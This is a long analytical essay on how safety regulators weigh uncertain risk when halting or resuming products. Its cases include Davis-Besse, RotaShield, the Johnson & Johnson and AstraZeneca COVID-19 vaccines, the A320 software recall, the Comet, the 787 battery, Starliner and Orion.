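Nuclear regulators do a similar calculation with core damage frequency, the estimated yearly probability that a reactor's fuel is severely damaged. To estimate it, engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, multiply the frequency of each by the chance that the safety systems fail to prevent such damage, and add up the results.

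Suppose a fault creates a 1% yearly chance of a leak, and the emergency systems would fail to handle one leak in 1,000. The fault then adds one in 100,000 a year to the core damage frequency. If the owner asks to run for seven more weeks before repairs, the delay adds about a one in 750,000 chance of core damage. Almost any short delay looks safe in this calculation, if both inputs are right.

The NRC also analyzes past events. Its Accident Sequence Precursor program, which began in 1979, calculates how likely core damage was, given the equipment that failed. An event counts as a precursor if the chance was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in 1,000. This gives the NRC evidence from near misses, which are far more common than accidents. But the results usually come too late to help with the original decision, because analysts first need to know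 what was wrong with the plant.

### Davis-Besse

In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of the nozzles, the tubes through which control rods enter the top of a reactor vessel. If such a crack went all the way around, the pressure inside could shoot the nozzle out, and coolant would escape through the hole. In August the NRC issued a bulletin asking the owners of the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait.

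FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant shut down for refueling at the end of March 2002. It argued that earlier inspections of the vessel head had found no sign of leaking nozzles. NRC staff were not satisfied and in November drafted an order to shut down the plant by the end of the year. The agency had not ordered a reactor to shut down since 1987.

FirstEnergy then offered to shut down the reactor on February 16 and, until then, to run it slightly cooler and keep more of its safety equipment available. The NRC accepted in early December and never issued the order.

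The plant shut down on February 16, and the inspection revealed several cracked nozzles. In early March, workers repairing one of them noticed that it had moved. Boric acid in the leaking coolant had eaten a cavity beside it, through more than six inches of steel. Only the vessel's thin stainless steel liner, which was not designed to withstand the pressure, still held the coolant in. Later research for the NRC suggested that the liner could have burst after as little as two more months of operation.

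The NRC had considered the chance that a nozzle would break off, but not that acid would dissolve the vessel head around it. It had also relied on inspections that were much less thorough than they sounded, because hardened boric acid hid part of the steel from workers. In a 2006 settlement, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

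Boric acid had also built up on the vessel head over several years, and rust and acid had repeatedly clogged the filters of the plant's air monitors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress, reported in 2004 that NRC inspectors at the plant knew of some of these signs but did not fully pass them on because they did not recognize what the signs could mean.

The GAO also found that the risk estimate behind the delay was too low, yet still exceeded the level the NRC generally accepted. NRC staff had used guidance meant for changes to a plant's license, and took about a year to fully document why they had agreed to the February date.

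An NRC task force concluded in September 2002 that the damage had been preventable. It blamed the NRC, FirstEnergy and the industry for failing to follow up on experience at other plants, and made 51 recommendations. That December, the agency's inspector general found that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the NRC's decision. The NRC also seemed to require absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut down a plant, although the law requires reasonable assurance that the plant is safe.

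NRC analysts later assessed the corroded head at Davis-Besse together with the plant's other faults, such as an emergency drain that debris could have blocked. They estimated the chance of core damage during the year before the shutdown at about six in 1,000, several times the threshold for a significant precursor.

### What the NRC changed

After Davis-Besse, the NRC adopted an internal procedure, LIC-504, for problems that emerge at operating plants and don't fit its usual processes. Staff first decide whether the plant needs immediate action. A core damage frequency of roughly one in 1,000 per year is a reason to shut the plant down, though staff can act at lower frequencies. If there is time, they write down and compare several options, such as requesting information, ordering an inspection or closing the plant.

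Staff consider the risk estimate alongside four other factors: whether the plant complies with the regulations, whether it still has several independent layers of protection, how much safety margin remains, and whether someone can monitor the problem. They must then record the decision and the uncertainties behind it. At Davis-Besse, the other factors could have shown that the case for waiting was weak even if the risk estimate had been low. A cracked nozzle breaches one of the main layers of protection, and nobody could monitor it while the reactor was running.

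The National Academies presented the NRC's general approach as an example for the FAA to follow. After the first MAX crash, the most important question was how urgently a fix was needed. The FAA's Seattle office judged urgency by two numbers from TARAM alone, although it had guidance for weighing other safety principles when deciding whether a fault was unsafe.

### The agencies' defenses

FAA Administrator Stephen Dickson told Congress that after the first 737 MAX crash "we really didn't know what the root cause" was. This is hard to accept as a reason for letting the aircraft fly, since uncertainty about the cause should have made the FAA less confident in its estimate of the risk. Dickson later wrote that the FAA had known about the faulty sensor and the part MCAS played. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, argued more persuasively that pilots are part of the design of every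 airliner and that regulators rely on them to handle many failures. But nobody had shown that ordinary pilots could handle this failure in aircraft whose manuals had not mentioned MCAS.

NRC officials replied that their decision had been about cracks, that nobody had told them of a cavity, and that FirstEnergy had supplied misleading information. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected the charge that money had driven the decision. The staff may well have acted in good faith. They had also won an earlier shutdown than FirstEnergy first wanted, without a legal fight over the order. Still, they knew that nobody had recently seen the whole vessel head clearly, and the bulletin was meant to make owners inspect their vessel heads.

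Both agencies had a precise number that depended on an assumption nobody had properly tested. The FAA could have tested its assumption by putting airline pilots in simulators, either while the fleet kept flying or while it was grounded. The NRC's only good test was a direct inspection, which required a shutdown. Delaying the shutdown at Davis-Besse therefore meant relying on the assumption for longer, with no chance of finding out whether it was true.

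In AeroSafety World's *Risk-Based Decision Making* (2015), Keith Frable, the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for United Airlines, described a smaller case that went better. United had missed a maintenance task connected with a directive meant to prevent thrust reversers from opening in flight, and Frable could have grounded 85 aircraft. The airline's engineers argued that the missed task only checked a backup system and had little to do with the danger. Frable let the aircraft fly, but United checked four that night and the rest within three days. The first four checks found no problem, which proved little because the same result could easily have come from a fleet in which a third of the aircraft were faulty. But checking the rest so soon meant that the fleet flew on an untested assumption for only one weekend.

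## Stopping on a handful of cases

Regulators have sometimes stopped a widely used product after very few cases. They acted on 15 reports about a rotavirus vaccine in 1999, six about the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine in 2021, and a single flight of an Airbus A320 in 2025. Later evidence confirmed that each vaccine had caused the reported harm. Investigators had not confirmed what happened on the Airbus by mid-2026.

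### RotaShield, 1999

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhea in infants. In the 1990s it hospitalized about 50,000 American children a year and killed about 20. The FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine made by Wyeth, on August 31, 1998. By July 7, 1999, the national database for reports of illness after vaccination had received 15 reports of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. Eight infants needed surgery to free the bowel, one lost seven inches of bowel, and all 15 recovered.

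The number of reports was not alarming by itself. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* estimated that infants had received 1.5 million doses, and that 14 to 16 infants would have developed intussusception by chance in the week after a dose. The database had received 12 reports of cases in the week after a dose.

But doctors report only some of the cases they see. According to CDC's 2004 retrospective, *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, the database had received four reports of intussusception after other vaccines in the previous eight years. Part of the increase was probably due to RotaShield's label, which listed the condition as a possible side effect and asked doctors to report it. The label included this because 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed the condition in trials, compared with 1 of 4,633 others, a difference that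 could easily have been due to chance.

The timing of the cases and the infants' ages were more worrying than the number of cases. Twelve of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose, and 13 fell ill after their first dose. Doctors are more likely to suspect a vaccine given last week than one given two months ago, so reporting habits could explain some of this clustering. The infants were young, with a median age of three months, while *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* puts the usual peak between five and nine months. The number of cases expected by chance was therefore probably below 14.

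The CDC also had preliminary data from a California health plan and from Minnesota. In the week after vaccination, the rates of intussusception were 314 and 292 cases per 100,000 infant-years, about six times the usual rate. The two rates were similar, but they were based on one case in California and three in Minnesota. The CDC acknowledged that neither study could establish a difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated infants.

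On July 16, the CDC recommended postponing the vaccine until November. The rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, and the agency expected more data before then. Most infants would therefore lose very little protection by waiting, so weak evidence was enough to justify the delay.

The new data confirmed the danger. A study of 429 infants with intussusception and 1,763 without it found that the risk was 37 times higher three to seven days after the first dose. A separate study of 463,277 children found a 30-fold increase. The CDC put the overall excess risk at between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 11,000 vaccinated infants. *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* records that the CDC's vaccine advisers voted on October 22 to stop recommending RotaShield. Wyeth withdrew the vaccine the same month.

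### What the withdrawal cost

The summer postponement was much easier to justify than the permanent withdrawal. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, giving RotaShield to every baby born in the United States, roughly four million a year, would have caused about 400 bowel obstructions a year. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, the vaccine was 70–90% effective against severe rotavirus disease in trials, so it might have prevented 35,000 or more hospital stays a year. Even American children may have been better off with the vaccine, though few died of rotavirus and many parents would find an injury caused by a vaccine harder to accept than one caused by the virus.

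The case for keeping the vaccine was far stronger in poor countries. Bhan and Green (2011), in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, called the withdrawal controversial because rotavirus was killing about 500,000 children a year in Africa and Asia. *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination*, a modelling analysis of 135 poorer countries, estimated that today's vaccines prevent 369 deaths for each death they cause through intussusception. Those vaccines cause about one excess case of intussusception per 46,000 children. If RotaShield had been equally effective, it would still have prevented about 80 deaths for each one it caused, despite its higher risk.

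The American decision left other countries free to use RotaShield, but Wyeth stopped supplying it. Health ministers would also have struggled to defend a vaccine that the United States no longer recommended for its own babies.

*The Rotavirus Vaccine Landscape, an Update* reports that seven years and several million deaths followed RotaShield's withdrawal before two replacements reached the market in 2006. The death toll overstates the harm done by the withdrawal because RotaShield would not have reached every child or saved every child it reached. Vaccines spread slowly in poor countries, and even in 2018 only 74 countries had the replacement Rotarix in national programs. If RotaShield had reached a tenth of the children at risk during those seven years and prevented half of the deaths among them, it would still have saved about 175,000 lives.

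The withdrawal led to better evidence. RotaShield's trials had been too small to detect its risk. Before the replacement vaccines were licensed, their makers tested each in more than 60,000 infants, enough to detect a risk like RotaShield's.

### The ten-day pause in 2021

The six cases that led to the Johnson & Johnson pause were in women aged 18 to 48. They developed clots in the veins that drain the brain and low platelet counts 6 to 13 days after vaccination. By April 13, 2021, one had died and another was critically ill.

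Clots in these veins affect roughly 2 to 16 people per million each year. Among 6.8 million people watched for two weeks, chance alone would produce between about half a case and four cases. Six clots on their own would have been suspicious but not decisive. The low platelet counts made the cases much more persuasive, because the combination was so rare that officials would have expected almost no cases by chance.

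European doctors had also just described the same illness after the AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses a similar modified virus. Their patients had antibodies that activated platelets, much as in a known reaction to the blood thinner heparin. The finding gave American officials a plausible mechanism. It was also urgent, because doctors normally treat clots with heparin, which might make this illness worse.

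The agencies could have warned doctors about heparin without pausing the vaccine, but a pause got doctors' attention quickly. It also disrupted vaccination relatively little, since Johnson & Johnson's vaccine accounted for less than 5% of US doses and the government had plenty of Pfizer's and Moderna's. The burden fell mainly on people who were hard to reach for a second dose, such as homeless people, for whom clinics preferred a single-dose vaccine.

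By April 23, the CDC had confirmed 15 cases among about eight million recipients. All were women, 13 of them under 50, and three had died. The CDC's advisers compared the risk with the COVID-19 cases that the vaccine would prevent:

| Per million doses given to women | Clots with low platelets | COVID-19 hospital stays prevented | COVID-19 deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–49 | 7 | 297 | 6 |
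| Aged 50 and over | 1 | 2,454 | 394 |

The advisers voted 10 to 4, with one abstention, to resume use for all adults, and the agencies lifted the pause that day with a warning about the clots. If a fifth of the cases were fatal, as in the first 15, the vaccine would still have prevented about four times as many deaths among younger women as it caused.

However, the table compared the vaccine with no vaccine. A woman who could get Pfizer's vaccine the same week was choosing between two vaccines, only one of which caused these clots. The case for resuming was good for people who would otherwise have gone unvaccinated, but poor for younger women who could get another vaccine.

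The government eventually adopted that comparison. In December 2021 the CDC recommended the other vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's. In May 2022 the FDA limited the Johnson & Johnson vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another. By then the agency had confirmed 60 cases, about three per million doses, and nine had been fatal. The illness was still rare, but there was less reason to accept even a small risk when safer vaccines were plentiful.

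### AstraZeneca in Europe

European authorities had faced the same problem a month earlier, with fewer spare doses. Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine on March 11, 2021, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed on March 15. The EMA advised countries to keep using the vaccine while it investigated. On March 18, after reviewing 25 cases among about 20 million vaccinated people, it concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks but that it could not rule out a link with rare clots. In April it listed the clots as a very rare side effect.

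The governments were right to take the clots seriously, and the EMA was right that a general halt could be dangerous during a wave of infections. In *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2 and enhance mortality from COVID-19 disease*, Faranda, Alberti and colleagues (2021) made a rough estimate that interrupting vaccination in France and Italy would cause far more deaths than the clots, even under pessimistic assumptions about the vaccine. The number of extra deaths depends on how quickly clinics make up the missed doses.

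Most countries soon settled on a narrower restriction. France resumed the vaccine only for people aged 55 and over, and Germany later limited it mainly to those over 60. Older people gained the most from vaccination, while the clots seemed to affect mainly younger people, so an age limit avoided much of the harm while giving up far less protection than a halt would have. Denmark, which had few infections and expected enough of the other vaccines, stopped using it altogether. Countries with different infection rates and supplies could reasonably reach different decisions from the same evidence.

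### Did the pauses damage confidence?

The halts reduced confidence in the vaccines concerned. In YouGov polls, the share of people who considered AstraZeneca's vaccine unsafe rose from 40% to 55% in Germany and from 43% to 61% in France between February and March 2021. After the American pause, the health research organization KFF found that 46% of adults were confident that Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was safe, compared with 69% for each of the other two vaccines.

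It is less clear whether people turned against vaccination in general. YouGov found little change in opinions of Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines. About a fifth of unvaccinated adults told KFF that the Johnson & Johnson news had changed their mind about COVID-19 vaccination in some way, yet overall willingness to be vaccinated hardly moved. American vaccinations fell sharply after mid-April, and critics blamed the pause. But many of the keenest adults had already had a dose by then, and every state paused at about the same time, so no state could serve as a comparison.

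Part of the disagreement may be about whether to judge a pause by its effect on willingness to be vaccinated or on trust in health authorities. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports survey experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Telling people plainly about a vaccine's drawbacks made them less willing to take it but more trusting of health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase willingness, and it reduced trust. A pause could therefore reduce demand for one vaccine while making people more likely to believe officials about the next. However, the experiments tested messages about an invented vaccine, and a real suspension is a much stronger warning than a paragraph in a survey.

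The longer history of rotavirus vaccines is mildly encouraging. *A qualitative assessment of factors influencing acceptance of a new rotavirus vaccine* identified RotaShield's abrupt withdrawal as a possible obstacle to its 2006 successor, RotaTeq. RotaTeq and Rotarix still became the world's most widely used rotavirus vaccines.

### One flight and 6,000 aircraft

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose pitched down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet and the autopilot stayed on, but 22 of the 124 people aboard had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial site that republishes National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records.

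Airbus traced the problem to the computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, the movable surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), an alert sent to airlines on November 28, identified the cause as one combination of hardware and a software version called L104. Airbus instructed airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. European and American regulators made this mandatory the same day. Airlines could fly an unmodified aircraft to a repair site, using up to three flights without passengers.

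About 6,000 aircraft potentially needed the change. By December 1, fewer than 100 were left to fix (Airbus, 2025). The alert estimated three hours of work for each aircraft. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) put the labor cost at $255 each for about 550 American aircraft, or $140,250 in total, excluding parts and canceled flights. Learmount (2025) reported in *Solar radiation and aircraft electronics* that some American travelers had delays over the Thanksgiving weekend, but that Britain had virtually no disruption. Learmount also noted that nearly 1,000 older aircraft might need new computers, which would take longer.

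One event was enough partly because a worse one could have destroyed an aircraft. The FAA warned that an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. Every affected computer also ran the same software, so there was little doubt that the fault could recur elsewhere. Grounding the 737 MAX after its first crash, by contrast, would have kept it out of service for months.

The ease of the fix probably mattered as much as the risk. If the 6,000 aircraft flew nine hours a day, they flew about 1.5 million hours in the 29 days between the incident and the order. Even if a pitch-down happened once in that many hours and always destroyed the aircraft, Europe's usual exposure limit would have allowed about 25 days for repairs. The real danger per event was presumably lower, since the only known case caused minor injuries. But airlines could remove the risk in an afternoon, so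 there was little reason to accept even a small one for another month.

A large solar storm could also affect many aircraft on the same day, and the average rate on ordinary days would then be a poor guide.

### Doubts about the Sun

Airbus (2025) told the public that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data that the flight controls needed. In *Expert comment* (2025), two radiation experts at the University of Surrey found this puzzling, because radiation at the aircraft's altitude had been normal on October 30. A major solar event did raise radiation at cruising altitudes to almost ten times normal, but not until November 11.

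A cosmic ray from outside the solar system could also have flipped a bit in the computer's memory, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. *Single Event Upset*, from Belgium's solar research center, SIDC, says this was more likely than a solar particle. It also says Airbus tested various scenarios on a simulator with real aircraft components and ruled out everything except radiation. This is useful evidence, but the engineers could rule out only the alternatives they thought to test.

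It is also unclear why the aircraft's other computers did not prevent the pitch-down. Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* explains that an A320 has two computers of this type and three others that cross-check commands, so a single wrong bit should not be enough to cause one. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026), a safety-critical software engineer suspected that L104 had added a function that the other computers did not cross-check, but acknowledged that this was a guess.

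*Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, says the incident likely occurred as control switched between two computers. Three passengers later sued JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's maker, Thales. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that their lawyers cited the notice to dispute the solar explanation and alleged that JetBlue knew of a recurring autopilot glitch. The switch does not rule out radiation, which could have caused it by flipping a bit. But if the alleged glitch was real and related, the October flight was not an isolated event.

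The NTSB's preliminary report, released on January 29, 2026, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, described a concern with the software's design as a possible contributing factor. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, issued by the European regulator EASA on July 8, still called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". It kept the ban on L104 but allowed airlines to install suitable later versions as well as L103+.

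Returning to L103+ made sense despite these doubts. If something new in L104 had made the computer vulnerable, removing L104 would help whether the trigger was a solar particle, a cosmic ray or an ordinary software fault. It would not help if the older version had the same weakness, so the investigation still mattered after the aircraft were flying again.

### When a few cases are enough

All three halts involved a possible severe harm and a specific pattern that made coincidence less likely. For RotaShield the pattern was mainly timing, for Johnson & Johnson it was a rare combination of symptoms, and for the A320 it was a fault that engineers had traced to one computer. Fifteen unrelated illnesses scattered over several months would have been much weaker evidence than 15 bowel obstructions concentrated in the week after a dose.

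The halts also did little harm, for reasons that would not apply everywhere. American clinics had other COVID-19 vaccines, and airlines had an older version of the software. American infants had no other rotavirus vaccine, but they could wait in July, when rotavirus was out of season. The same RotaShield evidence would have justified a much shorter pause, or none, in a country where children were dying of rotavirus that month.

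These examples are well-known halts rather than a representative sample, so they cannot show how often a few cases turn out to be a false alarm. They do suggest that regulators should consider more than a halt's planned length when judging the harm it could do. The CDC postponed RotaShield for less than four months, but American infants then had no rotavirus vaccine for almost seven years. Even a one-in-ten chance that the postponement would become permanent could have accounted for most of its expected harm.

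## Resuming without a known cause

Airlines could return the A320 to an older version of its software while investigators were still unsure what had gone wrong. Most products have no older version to go back to, so after halting a product, a regulator must decide how much it needs to know before allowing the product back into use.

One standard is to wait until engineers have found and removed the root cause. The other is to resume without knowing the root cause, once the maker has dealt with every cause that anyone finds credible and made the fault harmless if it recurs (containment of consequences).

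Fixing every credible cause can still leave a large chance that the fault remains, because the true cause may not be among them. If investigators are 80% sure that the true cause is on their list, and each fix has a 90% chance of working, the chance that they have removed the fault is 72%. Better fixes can't raise it above 80%. A barrier that contains the damage can work even if nobody thought of the true cause.

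### The Comet's return to service

In May 1952, de Havilland's Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It flew about twice as high as other airliners of the time, and the pressure difference between the inside and outside of its cabin was about 50% greater than usual. On January 10, 1954, a Comet broke up in good weather near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. BOAC, which operated the plane, suspended its Comet passenger flights.

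The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes how a committee from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which advised the government on airworthiness, next listed possible causes. They included vibrating control surfaces, gusts, faulty controls, metal fatigue in the wing, weak window panels and an engine fire, which the committee thought most likely. Engineers then made many changes. They even put steel plate around parts of the engines in case a turbine blade broke off, though no blade was known to have failed in that type of engine.

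Lord Brabazon, the Board's chairman, wrote that the changes would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". A second advisory body, the Air Safety Board, acknowledged that nobody had found the cause and that it could not rule out a common cause with the loss of another Comet in a storm near Calcutta in 1953. It still recommended returning the Comet to normal service without special restrictions.

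Flights resumed on March 23. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people aboard.

### Why the changes missed metal fatigue

Metal under a repeated load can crack from fatigue at a stress it would easily survive once. A Comet's cabin took such a load on every flight, when the crew pressurized and then depressurized it. None of the changes addressed fatigue in the cabin, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, because a de Havilland test had seemed to rule it out. In 1953 the company had applied the working pressure to a section of cabin about 16,000 times before the skin cracked at the corner of a window. It expected a Comet to make only 10,000 flights in its life.

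But de Havilland had earlier used the same section for strength tests, at up to twice the working pressure. Those tests permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, where the stress was highest. The stretching reduced the stress there in later cycles at normal pressure, so the section lasted much longer than a new cabin would have. Its long record of successful cycles was therefore a poor guide to the life of the cabins that airlines were flying.

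The court did not blame de Havilland, whose methods were good practice at the time. The decision to resume flights in March is harder to defend, because important evidence was still arriving. The Elba aircraft's engines reached de Havilland's engine company two days before flights resumed, and the front of the cabin reached investigators three weeks after flights resumed. The wreckage eventually showed that no engine had failed and that the fire had started after the cabin broke up. A few more weeks on the ground might have let investigators rule out the committee's leading theory. But officials in March did not expect the navy to recover nearly as much wreckage as it did.

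### The tank test

After the Naples crash, the government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness, and the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough took over the investigation. The Establishment's director, Sir Arnold Hall, ordered a repeated-pressure test of a whole cabin. Investigators had begun to suspect the cabin partly because the changes made after Elba seemed to rule out many other causes.

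Engineers put a Comet's fuselage in a tank, filled both with water, and pumped more water into the cabin to simulate the pressure of each flight. They used water because it hardly compresses, so the cabin would split rather than explode. Air at that pressure would have burst the cabin with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. The aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurized flights, and after 1,830 more simulated flights in the tank, its cabin failed at the corner of a window.

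Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not fully convinced, because it seemed unlikely that two cabins would fail so early if a typical one lasted about 3,000 pressurized flights. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 and the Naples aircraft 900. The court replied that the lives of nominally identical structures under high stress can differ by a factor of nine, and that a single test could not show whether the aircraft tested in the tank was typical.

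The wreckage provided more persuasive evidence. Searchers looked farther back along the Elba aircraft's path, and an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with signs of fatigue beside a window, in the area where the cabin had first split. Investigators now had a test that reproduced the failure and matching signs of fatigue on the aircraft that had crashed, whereas the committee that cleared the Comet to fly in March had only a list of possible causes.

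Knowing the cause also made the remedy clearer. Hall told the court that the Comet needed only a thicker skin and some strengthening, according to *“Slight” Changes Needed*, a newspaper report from November 1954. These changes were still too expensive to make to the existing aircraft. The government told Parliament that the Comet I would need "extensive and costly modifications" to carry airline passengers again (Hansard (1955)). A redesigned Comet did not enter airline service until 1958. From 1956, British rules required a repeated-pressure test on a complete cabin not previously used for strength tests.

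### The 787 battery

On January 7, 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways 787, which made an emergency landing in Japan. The 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours, according to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). Boeing had estimated that a battery cell would overheat and vent about once in 10 million flight hours. At that rate, the chance of two or more such events in 52,000 hours would have been about one in 74,000.

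The FAA grounded the six American 787s on the day of the second battery failure, and other countries also stopped flights. Two failures were enough to discredit the estimate the FAA had relied on, so it could act without knowing why the batteries had failed.

Boeing based its estimate on about 14,000 industrial cells made by the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, none of which had failed. If each cell had run for two years, the rule of three would have supported a failure rate of one in 10 million hours for an eight-cell battery. The record may therefore have been large enough, but GS Yuasa had not analyzed whether those cells operated in conditions like those on an aircraft.

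Boeing also assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would not spread to the others. In a 2006 test, GS Yuasa had driven a steel nail into one cell of a battery. The cell produced smoke, but its neighbors did not vent. The NTSB criticized Boeing's reliance on this test for several reasons:

- GS Yuasa did not run it at the battery's maximum operating temperature.
- The battery was an early version, and its case was not electrically grounded as it would be on the aircraft.
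- Nobody repeated the test to see whether the result was typical.

When the NTSB and a testing laboratory ran a nail test at the maximum temperature after the Boston fire, the failure spread to every cell. In Japanese tests, it spread in two batteries out of three. Boeing's safety assessment had not explicitly stated or justified the assumption that a failure would stay in one cell, or considered the consequences if it did not. The FAA had not required Boeing to test the assumption.

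### A steel box instead of an explanation

Investigators established that an internal short circuit started the Boston fire, but heat had destroyed the evidence of what caused the short. They found several possible causes. GS Yuasa's manufacturing process could leave wrinkles or metal debris in a cell, and its inspections might miss them. In one test, the area around a rivet reached 315°F. Cells began to heat themselves at 144°F, below the battery's approved limit of 158°F.

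Boeing's redesign did not depend on which of these possibilities was correct. The company changed the charging system and manufacturing checks to make a cell failure less likely, and added insulation to stop a failure from spreading. It also put each battery in a sealed stainless steel enclosure, with a duct to carry heat and gas out of the aircraft. The FAA approved the changes in April 2013, and the order allowing modified aircraft to fly took effect 100 days after the grounding.

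The enclosure did not make the other changes unnecessary. Boeing's safety target for a battery fire was less than one in a billion flight hours. The table shows how reliable the enclosure would have to be to meet that target, if every battery failure could cause a dangerous fire without it:

| How often a battery fails | How often the enclosure may fail to contain it |
|---|---|
| Once in 26,000 flight hours, as in early service | 1 time in 38,000 |
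| Once in 1 million | 1 time in 1,000 |
| Once in 10 million, as Boeing first estimated | 1 time in 100 |

Nobody could burn 38,000 batteries to check the first figure, but a few dozen or a few hundred tests could provide useful evidence about the last one. Containment is therefore much easier to demonstrate if the maker also reduces the number of failures, even if it doesn't know which change reduced them.

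In January 2014, one cell vented in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Narita, near Tokyo. The failure did not spread to the rest of the battery, and smoke left the aircraft through the duct. The protection worked, but one failed cell tested the enclosure much less than a fire in all eight would have.

The event also suggested that failures were still more common than Boeing had first estimated. At the estimated rate of one failure in 10 million flight hours, there would have been only about a 3% chance of any failure by then, even if 100 aircraft had flown ten hours a day since the April order. It was still reasonable to let the 787 fly while investigators examined the battery, because the case for flying rested largely on containing failures. If it had depended on preventing them, the event would have been a good reason to ground the aircraft again.

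Official reviews disagreed about the original design. In March 2014 a joint FAA and Boeing review found that the 787 "was soundly designed". Eight months later, the NTSB blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing. The NTSB has the better case on the battery, since the aircraft needed a steel box that its designers had not thought necessary.

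### Starliner

On June 5, 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule took Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. The mission was supposed to last 8 to 14 days (Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation*, 2026). On the way, Starliner leaked helium, which pushes propellant to its thrusters, and five of the small thrusters that steer it failed. Ground tests later suggested that overheated Teflon seals had obstructed the flow of propellant (Particle News' *NASA Labels Boeing Starliner Test a Type A Mishap*).

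This was a plausible cause, but engineers could not inspect the thrusters in orbit. They could not inspect them afterward either, because the thrusters were on a section that Starliner discards before landing. Boeing thought the capsule was safe enough to bring the crew home. NASA was less willing to trust predictions of how the thrusters would behave on the return flight, and in August it decided to send Starliner back without the crew. The capsule landed safely in September. Wilmore and Williams returned in a SpaceX Dragon capsule the following March.

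The safe landing is only weak evidence that Boeing was right. Suppose one engineer had put the chance of losing the capsule at 1 in 20, and another at 1 in 1,000. A safe landing had a 95% chance under the first estimate and a 99.9% chance under the second. Someone who considered both estimates equally likely before the landing should have given the 1-in-1,000 estimate only about a 51% chance afterward.

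The decision also depended on the alternative. NASA could bring the astronauts home in a Dragon, a capsule that had carried many crews before. This took up two seats and kept the astronauts in space for about nine months, which was a serious burden but much better than a 1 in 20 chance of death. If no other capsule had been available, the same evidence about the thrusters might have justified using Starliner.

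In February 2026 NASA released its investigation of the flight and classified it as a "Type A" mishap, its most serious category, which also includes the losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia (Bloomberg Government, *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters*, 2026). Investigators found hardware failures, gaps in the tests meant to qualify the capsule for flight, and problems with leadership and culture at both NASA and Boeing. These findings are stronger evidence for NASA's caution about the return than the safe landing is against it. They also raise the question of whether NASA should have put a crew aboard at all, since thrusters had already failed on an uncrewed Starliner flight in 2022.

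### Orion's heat shield

NASA's Orion capsule has a heat shield made of Avcoat, a material that slowly chars and wears away during reentry. After the uncrewed Artemis I flight around the Moon in 2022, engineers found that chunks of charred material had broken off, which their model had not predicted. In May 2024, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* reported that NASA was considering either a modified shield or a different path through the atmosphere. Bolts that join two parts of the spacecraft had also melted and eroded unexpectedly, so NASA slightly changed their design and added material to block the heat.

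Engineers eventually concluded that gas had built up inside the Avcoat and cracked it. On Artemis I, Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, risen and then descended again, a maneuver called a skip entry. According to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, this path contributed greatly to the pressure. The more permeable parts of the shield, where gas could escape, did not lose char in the same way. This was good evidence for the engineers' explanation because both kinds of material had been through the same reentry.

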